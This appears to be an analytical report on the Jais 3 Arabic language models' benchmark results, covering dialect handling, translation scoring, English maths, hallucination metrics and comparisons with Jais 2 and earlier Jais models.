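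The models were much worse at recognising dialects than at answering questions in them. Asked to identify the dialect from six varieties, they chose correctly 18.4% of the time on average, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing. Stating the dialect in the prompt lowered accuracy on the questions by about two points. Translating the questions into English first raised it by 5.6 points, but most of that gain came from two models with weak Arabic.

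Jais 3 7B gets 83.6% on these questions, while the best of the 19 models got 59.9%. Altakrori and colleagues scored models by the probabilities of the answer options, whereas the Jais Team scored written answers and removed faulty questions. These differences had little effect on the six older models that appear in both sets of results, whose scores differ by about two points at most, so the improvement is real. It isn't specific to Jais 3, since Gemma 4 12B gets 83.5%. Much of it comes from reasoning before answering, as the 7B gets 66.2% in low-thinking mode.

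It is still unclear how much worse Jais 3 scores when a question is in dialect instead of MSA, because the Jais Team ran only the dialect versions of the questions, not the matching MSA and English ones. The team's separate MSA exam test has different questions, so the 1.7-point difference between the 7B model's two scores doesn't measure the effect of dialect. The main results also combine the five dialects, which could hide a weakness in one of them.

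### Writing in a requested dialect

A model may understand a question in Moroccan Arabic and still answer in MSA. The translation test is the closest the Jais Team comes to measuring this. It has 34 directions, the number needed to translate both ways between English and MSA, and between each of those and eight dialects. On that count, only 16 of the 34 require the model to write in a dialect.

On the published scale of 100, the judge's limit for a translation written mostly in MSA instead of the requested dialect is 60. Suppose that a model translates perfectly into English and MSA but never writes a word of dialect. It could still score

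(18 × 100 + 16 × 60) / 34 = 81.

A score in the low eighties is therefore no evidence that a model can write dialect. Qwen3.5-397B scored 83.6, only slightly above this level. The 375B Jais 3 scored 91.9, so it must have averaged at least 83 in the 16 dialect directions, even if all its other translations were perfect. It evidently writes in the requested dialect most of the time, unless the judge, Gemma 4, scored it too high.

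The test uses separate sentences, so it can't support the announcement's claim that Jais 3 stays consistent in a dialect throughout a document. The other dialect tests can't support that claim either.

The smaller models are weak at converting between Arabic script and Arabizi. Their Moroccan scores stay at about 79 from 0.9B to 7B, despite the large share of Arabizi in the training text. Reasoning seems to lower scores on this task. In low-thinking mode, the 7B's score rises from 79.1 to 93.5 for Moroccan and from 77.0 to 87.6 for Egyptian. The 375B also improves in Egyptian, from 85.0 to 90.7, so low-thinking mode is usually the better setting for this conversion.

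### English and reasoning

The English tests compare Jais 3 with rival models but not with K2 Horizon, the model it was adapted from, so they measure how good its English is but not how much ability was lost in the adaptation. The agent tests, most of them in English, give better evidence of that. The models up to 36B largely kept K2 Horizon's skills, but the 375B model lost some.

Jais 3's strongest English results are in mathematics. In AIME, an American school competition, each model tried every problem eight times. The 3.7B model solved the 2025 problems in 91.3% of attempts, more than Gemma 4 31B, and the 32B model did so in 99.2% (238 of 240). From 3.7B upwards, Jais 3 scores higher than other open models of its size on both the 2025 and 2026 problems. It also writes short programs well, and the models of 32B and above score over 94% on both coding tests.

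Jais 3 is weaker on general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, the 375B is 5.3 points behind Qwen3.5-397B and slightly behind the 32B Jais 3. The 375B has more than ten times as many parameters as the 32B, which should help it store facts, so it may have lost some knowledge during adaptation. A K2 Horizon score on the same test would show whether it did. The 0.9B also trails Qwen3.5-2B by 12 points, but that model is about twice its size.

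Long conversations are another weakness. On MultiChallenge, the 375B passes 57.4% of the tests, compared with 70.9% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and the gap at 32B is also about 14 points. The fine-tuning data included a small set of conversations modelled on this test, but evidently not enough to close the gap. A user who states a requirement early in a long conversation would be wise to repeat it before the final request.

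The Arabic version of the long-document test is a translation of the English one, so scores in the two languages can be compared directly. The Jais 3 models do almost equally well in both. The 7B model scores 65% in each language and the 375B model scores 77% in each, while the 3.7B, 32B and 36B models score three or four percentage points lower in Arabic. The test has only 100 questions, so differences of that size could be due to chance. Gemma 4 12B drops from 61% in English to 49% in Arabic.

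### Knowing more or declining more often

The Jais Team says that Jais 3 produces "far fewer hallucinations", meaning false statements presented as fact. Its main evidence comes from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 questions about obscure facts, which it ran in English and Arabic. A judge model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The team then calculates

non-hallucination rate = not attempted / (not attempted + incorrect).

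This formula leaves out correct answers, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 100%. The team also reports an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The two published scores are enough to work out how many answers of each kind a model gave, which the table shows for the Arabic questions.

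| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Non-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 32B | 47 | 285 | 668 | 70.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 102 | 804 | 94 | 10.5% |
| Jais 3 375B | 54 | 220 | 726 | 76.7% |
| Jais 3 375B, low-thinking | 140 | 856 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 528 | 465 | 7 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 249 | 445 | 306 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 729 | 271 | 0 | 0.0% |
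| GPT-5.6 Sol | 722 | 274 | 4 | 1.4% |

The claim is true against most open models of similar size. The 32B Jais 3 gives 285 wrong answers, compared with 804 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. There are exceptions among the small models, such as Gemma 4 E2B, which declines to answer about as often as the 3.7B Jais 3.

The claim is misleading when Jais 3 is compared with the best closed models. The non-hallucination rate is 76.7% for the 375B and 1.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but their numbers of wrong answers are much closer, at 220 and 274. GPT-5.6 Sol has few wrong answers because it answers 722 questions correctly, whereas Jais 3 has few because it rarely answers.

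The answers the 375B does give in high-thinking mode are still unreliable. It is right on 20% of the Arabic questions it attempts (54 of 274), compared with 14% in low-thinking mode, where it attempts nearly all of them. High-thinking mode is therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the questions the model can answer. It does this better in English, where the model is right on 32% of its attempts (30 of 93), compared with 13% in low-thinking mode (134 of 995).

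This caution is still valuable for some uses. In high-thinking mode, the 375B model gives 86 fewer correct Arabic answers but 636 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile for anyone who would act on a false answer. The Jais Team points out that an agent can search for a fact it is unsure of. The model's training data included records of an agent doing that, but the team did not test whether those records caused the behaviour. The caution disappears almost entirely on this test in low-thinking mode, so an application that needs it has to keep high-thinking mode on.

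Two other tests produce similar results. On AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 topics in English, the 375B answers 20.5% of the questions correctly and has a non-hallucination rate of 82.6%, compared with 70.5% and 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. HalluScore tests whether an Arabic model accepts a false assumption, for example when asked which year Cairo hosted the Olympic Games. About 43% of its questions have a false premise or no possible answer. The 375B scores 70.9%, almost the same as the best open model and Claude Sonnet 5, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 86.0%. HalluScore counts only correct responses, so a model gains nothing by declining to answer ordinary questions.

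### Independent tests

Every score for the Jais 3 language models comes from their developers, and the sources consulted contain no independent test of them. Jais Speech was at least tested in EchoNova's comparison.

An obvious outside test for Jais 3 would be *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. It appeared ten months before Jais 3, and its best open-weight model at the time was a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The center turned off reasoning in models that allowed this and excluded the rest. Under those rules Jais 3 would have to run in low-thinking mode, and it would probably rank well below where the developers' main results suggest.

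## Jais 3 compared with the earlier Jais models

The earlier Jais models could hold a conversation in Arabic and English, but Jais 3 is the first generation built to carry out tasks. Its developers trained the first Jais model from scratch in 2023, adapted some of the 2024 models from Meta's Llama 2, trained Jais 2 from scratch in 2025 and adapted Jais 3 from an existing model.

### The first models

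The first Jais model came out in August 2023 and had 13 billion parameters. Its developers wanted an open model trained on a large share of Arabic text, unlike the multilingual models of the time (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023, *Jais and Jais-chat*). Their main problem was a shortage of Arabic text. They could assemble only 55 billion tokens, while English collections ran to two trillion.

Sahu and colleagues machine-translated English Wikipedia articles and books, which brought the Arabic text to 72 billion tokens, and repeated it 1.6 times to get 116 billion. They then added 232 billion tokens of English and 46 billion of program code, for a total of 395 billion. The English text was meant to teach reasoning and general knowledge, and they report that these abilities carried over into Arabic. Before repetition, about a quarter of the Arabic text was translated, compared with just over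 half of the Arabic in Jais 3's main training stage.

The developers later scaled the design up to 30 billion parameters. According to Inception's *Jais Family Model Card*, the longest training run used 1.67 trillion tokens, 490 billion of them Arabic, and extended the context window in steps from about 2,000 tokens to 16,384. The 30B models became part of a family of 20, half base models and half chat versions, released in 2024 with 590 million to 70 billion parameters. The card lists Modern Standard Arabic as the only variety of Arabic they were made for.

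### From scratch or from Llama 2

Developers who train a model from scratch choose its vocabulary, its architecture and all the training text, but they have to teach it everything. Adapting a finished model saves much of that work. The disadvantage of adapting Llama 2 in 2024 was its vocabulary, which split Arabic words into very small pieces.

The developers built six of the 20 models in the 2024 family on Llama 2. They added 32,000 Arabic tokens from the Jais 30B vocabulary to Llama 2's vocabulary, which made it more than three times as efficient at representing Arabic text. Each new token also needed a vector that Llama 2's layers could use. Jais 30B already had a vector for each token, but the two models arrange their vectors differently.

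The developers solved this with the English tokens that both vocabularies contained. They learned a table of numbers *W* that converts the Jais vector of each shared English token *t* into approximately its Llama vector:

*W* · *e*(Jais, *t*) ≈ *e*(Llama, *t*).

The developers then multiplied the Jais vector of each Arabic token by the same *W*. If Jais 30B had placed بيت ("house") close to the English "house", the converted vector should be close to the vector for "house" in Llama 2. The new vectors still tended to be too long, so the developers trained only the token vectors for about the first 15 billion tokens before training the whole model.

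The model card gives results for both methods at two similar sizes. The token counts exclude Llama 2's own pretraining.

| Chat model | Method | Training tokens | Of which Arabic | Arabic average | English average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B | From scratch | 480 billion | 141 billion | 48.7 | 56.0 |
| 7B | From Llama 2 | 39 billion | 19 billion | 46.1 | 58.5 |
| 13B | From scratch | 480 billion | 141 billion | 50.3 | 57.5 |
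| 13B | From Llama 2 | 280 billion | 140 billion | 50.3 | 58.5 |

The two 13B models trained on almost the same amount of Arabic text and had the same Arabic score, but the adapted one scored slightly higher in English. At the smaller size, the adapted model trained on about a seventh as much Arabic text as the other model and scored 2.6 points lower. The 70B model, which was adapted from Llama 2 and trained on 334 billion Arabic tokens, had the best Arabic average in the family, at 52.9.

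### Jais 2

Jais 2 was released in December 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. MBZUAI presented it as a model of everyday Arabic, including dialects, code-switching and an informal tone. Its developers prepared separate fine-tuning data for poetry, cooking, Islamic questions and dream interpretation.

The developers trained both sizes of Jais 2 from scratch. The pretraining mixture was 28% Arabic, 40% general web text, 20% mathematics, 10% code and 2% synthetic text, and totalled about 2.2 trillion tokens. Training from scratch let the developers choose even the English text for its effect on Arabic. *Jais 2* describes trials of three English web collections with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. At the largest size, the average Arabic scores were 40.7%, 40.8% and 41.4%, and the developers used the third collection. The differences were small, and the ranking changed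 with model size.

After pretraining Jais 2, the developers trained it further on selected Arabic text and synthetic lessons, with replay making up half of the mixture. They had therefore already used continual pretraining on their own model before they applied it to K2 Horizon.

### Why Jais 3 went back to adaptation

By the autumn of 2026, MBZUAI had a much stronger starting point of its own in K2 Horizon. Its mid-sized models had been trained on about ten times as many tokens as Jais 2, and they could already reason at length and use tools. Training Jais 3 from scratch would have meant repeating all of that training.

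K2 Horizon's vocabulary already had enough Arabic tokens, so the Jais Team no longer needed a conversion table like *W* or a separate stage to train new vectors.

K2 Horizon's tokenizer may not be the most efficient for Arabic. Sahu and colleagues reported 1.05 tokens per Arabic word for the first Jais model, while the Jais Team measured 1.86 for Jais 3. The two teams used different texts and may have counted words differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

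| | Jais 2 | Jais 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 8B, 70B | 0.9B, 3.7B, 7B, 32B, 36B, 375B |
| Starting point | Trained from scratch | Finished K2 Horizon models |
| Arabic data | 624 billion tokens in pretraining | About 133 billion tokens in the main stage, after K2 Horizon's own Arabic |
| Tokenizer | Own vocabulary of 150,272 tokens | K2 Horizon's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens (64,256 for the 0.9B) |
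| Context window | 8,192 tokens | 512K tokens (128K for the 0.9B) |
| Reasoning modes | No separate modes | High-thinking and low-thinking |
| Tools | Below 1% on every agent test | Trained for tool use, files and web search |
| Speech | Text only | Separate recogniser, Jais Speech |
| Openness | Model weights | Weights, five checkpoints per size, code, logs and data samples |

The biggest practical difference is Jais 3's longer context window. Jais 2 8B has a window of 8,192 tokens, according to Inception42's model card. Even at Jais 3's rate of 1.86 tokens per word, that would hold only about 4,400 Arabic words for the prompt and answer combined, too few for a long contract or most of the office tasks in Jais 3's training data.

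Jais 2 also needs more memory for each token of text. In the 8B model, each of the 26 attention heads stores its own keys and values, so one token takes

2 × 32 layers × 26 heads × 128 × 2 bytes = 425,984 bytes,

which is 2.9 times as much as in Jais 3 7B. With a 512K window, the attention cache alone would reach 223 gigabytes, compared with 77 for Jais 3 7B.

Cerebras supplied the computers for nearly all of Jais 2's training, but for Jais 3 it supplied them only for the continual pretraining of two models.

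The Jais Chat app had speech features before Jais 3. An Inception press release on Zawya, probably from 2025, describes an update that could transcribe Arabic dialects and read text aloud. The update also offered three language models: Jais 30B for speed, Jais 70B for accuracy and K2-Diamond-Chat for mathematics and programming. Jais 3 handles both Arabic and mathematics in one model. The press release describes the audio functions only as part of the app, whereas developers can download Jais Speech and build it into their own products. *Jais 3* lists the speech recogniser as Jais-ASR, with an Apache 2.0 licence.

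### What Jais 3 took from Jais 2

Jais 3 reuses much of Jais 2's data but none of its parameters. The Jais Team took the instructions written for Jais 2's fine-tuning, generated new answers and used a model to judge the results. The judge rejected 21%, leaving 1.81 million examples for continual pretraining. The new translation examples also reuse 465,692 passages from Jais 2's translation data, and Jais 2 generated some of the dialect text.

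Another 115,800 examples, all in Arabic, came from Jais 2's safety data. The team also collected 1,761 questions about Islam and the UAE that an earlier Jais model had answered unsafely or inaccurately, and wrote twelve variants of each. Some variants were disguised harmful requests that the model should refuse, and others were harmless questions on the same subject that it should answer.

### Scores on the same tests

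The Jais Team ran both Jais 2 models on the same corrected tests as Jais 3. The table pairs models that are natural replacements for each other. All figures are percentages, and the first row is a plain average of the same 24 Arabic scores as in the comparison by model size.

| Test | Jais 2 8B | Jais 3 7B | Jais 2 70B | Jais 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 Arabic scores | 60.8 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 87.5 |
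| Arabic exams (ArabicMMLU) | 70.4 | 85.2 | 80.7 | 88.6 |
| Saudi mathematics aptitude test | 35.7 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 98.5 |
| Islamic inheritance law | 29.1 | 88.5 | 42.2 | 95.9 |
| Grammar and vowel marks | 49.2 | 93.2 | 64.1 | 94.3 |
| Dialect identification | 48.4 | 69.0 | 65.1 | 70.6 |
| Exam questions in five dialects | 54.6 | 83.6 | 67.6 | 88.5 |
| Emirati culture and dialect (Alyah) | 76.4 | 80.7 | 84.5 | 83.0 |
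| Arabic poetry | 60.5 | 69.4 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| Egyptian to and from Arabizi | 88.8 | 77.0 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
| English competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 0.4 | 90.0 | 5.0 | 99.2 |
| Harmful English requests refused (HarmBench) | 81.3 | 96.0 | 71.0 | 97.5 |

Jais 3 7B is better than Jais 2 8B on 23 of the 24 Arabic scores. Jais 3 32B is better than Jais 2 70B on 21 of them, although it has less than half as many parameters. The 0.9B Jais 3 model averages 71.5, about the same as Jais 2 70B.

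Part of this lead comes from reasoning before each answer, which Jais 2 did not do. In low-thinking mode, Jais 3 7B still has a large lead over Jais 2 8B, though it shrinks from 22.5 points to 14.1. This is the fairer comparison for someone who needs quick answers.

The older 70B model remains competitive in the subjects its developers emphasised. It scores slightly higher on poetry than the 375B Jais 3 model, which gets 73.2%. On Emirati culture, it beats the 32B model but not the 375B, which gets 87.6%. Jais 2 8B is also much better than Jais 3 7B at converting Egyptian Arabizi, although Jais 3 7B nearly catches up in low-thinking mode.

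Jais 2's developers trained it specifically to identify dialects. Even so, the 0.9B Jais 3 model scored slightly higher than Jais 2 70B on a dialect identification test. The 32B Jais 3 model scored only 5.5 points higher than Jais 2 70B.

The Jais models can be compared only on scores from the same test run. Inception42 reports that Jais 2 8B follows 58.2% of the prompts in an Arabic version of IFEval, while the Jais Team measured 61.6% for the same model on its own version. Averages are even harder to compare because they also depend on which tests are included. Jais 3 7B averages 79.6 on the tests used for the launch announcement and 83.3 on the 24 scores here. Neither figure can be meaningfully compared with the best 2024 model's average of 52.9, which came from 14 other tests.

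### Is Jais 3 the "clearest step up yet"?

The launch claim that Jais 3 is the "clearest step up yet" is right for agent work. Neither Jais 2 model reached 1% on any of the agent tests, while Jais 3 7B passed 45.5% of the Arabic office tasks. Jais 2's short context window probably made many of these tasks impossible for it.

Jais 2 was also a large improvement over its predecessor in ordinary Arabic use. On Inception42's version of Arabic IFEval, the score rose from 22.5% for the 6.7B model of 2024 to 58.2% for Jais 2 8B. On the Jais Team's version, it rose from 61.6% for Jais 2 8B to 80.2% for Jais 3 7B. Both increases cut the share of failed prompts by nearly half.

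It is harder to say how much of Jais 3's improvement comes from K2 Horizon and how much from the Arabic training. The main results in *Jais 3* leave out the K2 Horizon models, so readers cannot compare the two sets of models test by test. A rough substitute is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a general model of similar size that reasons before answering but has no special focus on Arabic.

| Test | Jais 2 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Jais 3 7B |
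|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 Arabic scores | 60.8 | 73.4 | 83.3 |
| Saudi mathematics aptitude test | 35.7 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Islamic inheritance law | 29.1 | 61.1 | 88.5 |
| Dialect identification | 48.4 | 35.7 | 69.0 |
| Arabic instructions (AraIFBench) | 21.1 | 58.3 | 91.6 |

Qwen does as well as Jais 3 in mathematics, so Jais 3's 61-point gain there probably comes more from K2 Horizon's reasoning than from the Arabic training. The same is likely true of English mathematics, programming and most of the agent skills. But Qwen is worse than Jais 2 at identifying dialects, which suggests that general ability is not enough for that task and that Jais 3's advantage comes from the Arabic training. Inheritance law seems to need both general ability and Arabic training, since answering the questions requires knowledge of the rules and then calculation with fractions. On AraIFBench, much of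 Jais 3's lead over Qwen must come from training with the same programs that check the test's answers.

K2 Horizon was probably weaker in Arabic than Qwen before the adaptation, so this comparison may overstate the adaptation's effect. The adaptation raised the 7B model's average on the launch tests by 23 points, so the Arabic training evidently did more than add dialects and local knowledge. It also seems to have helped the model apply reasoning it had learned mainly in English to Arabic.
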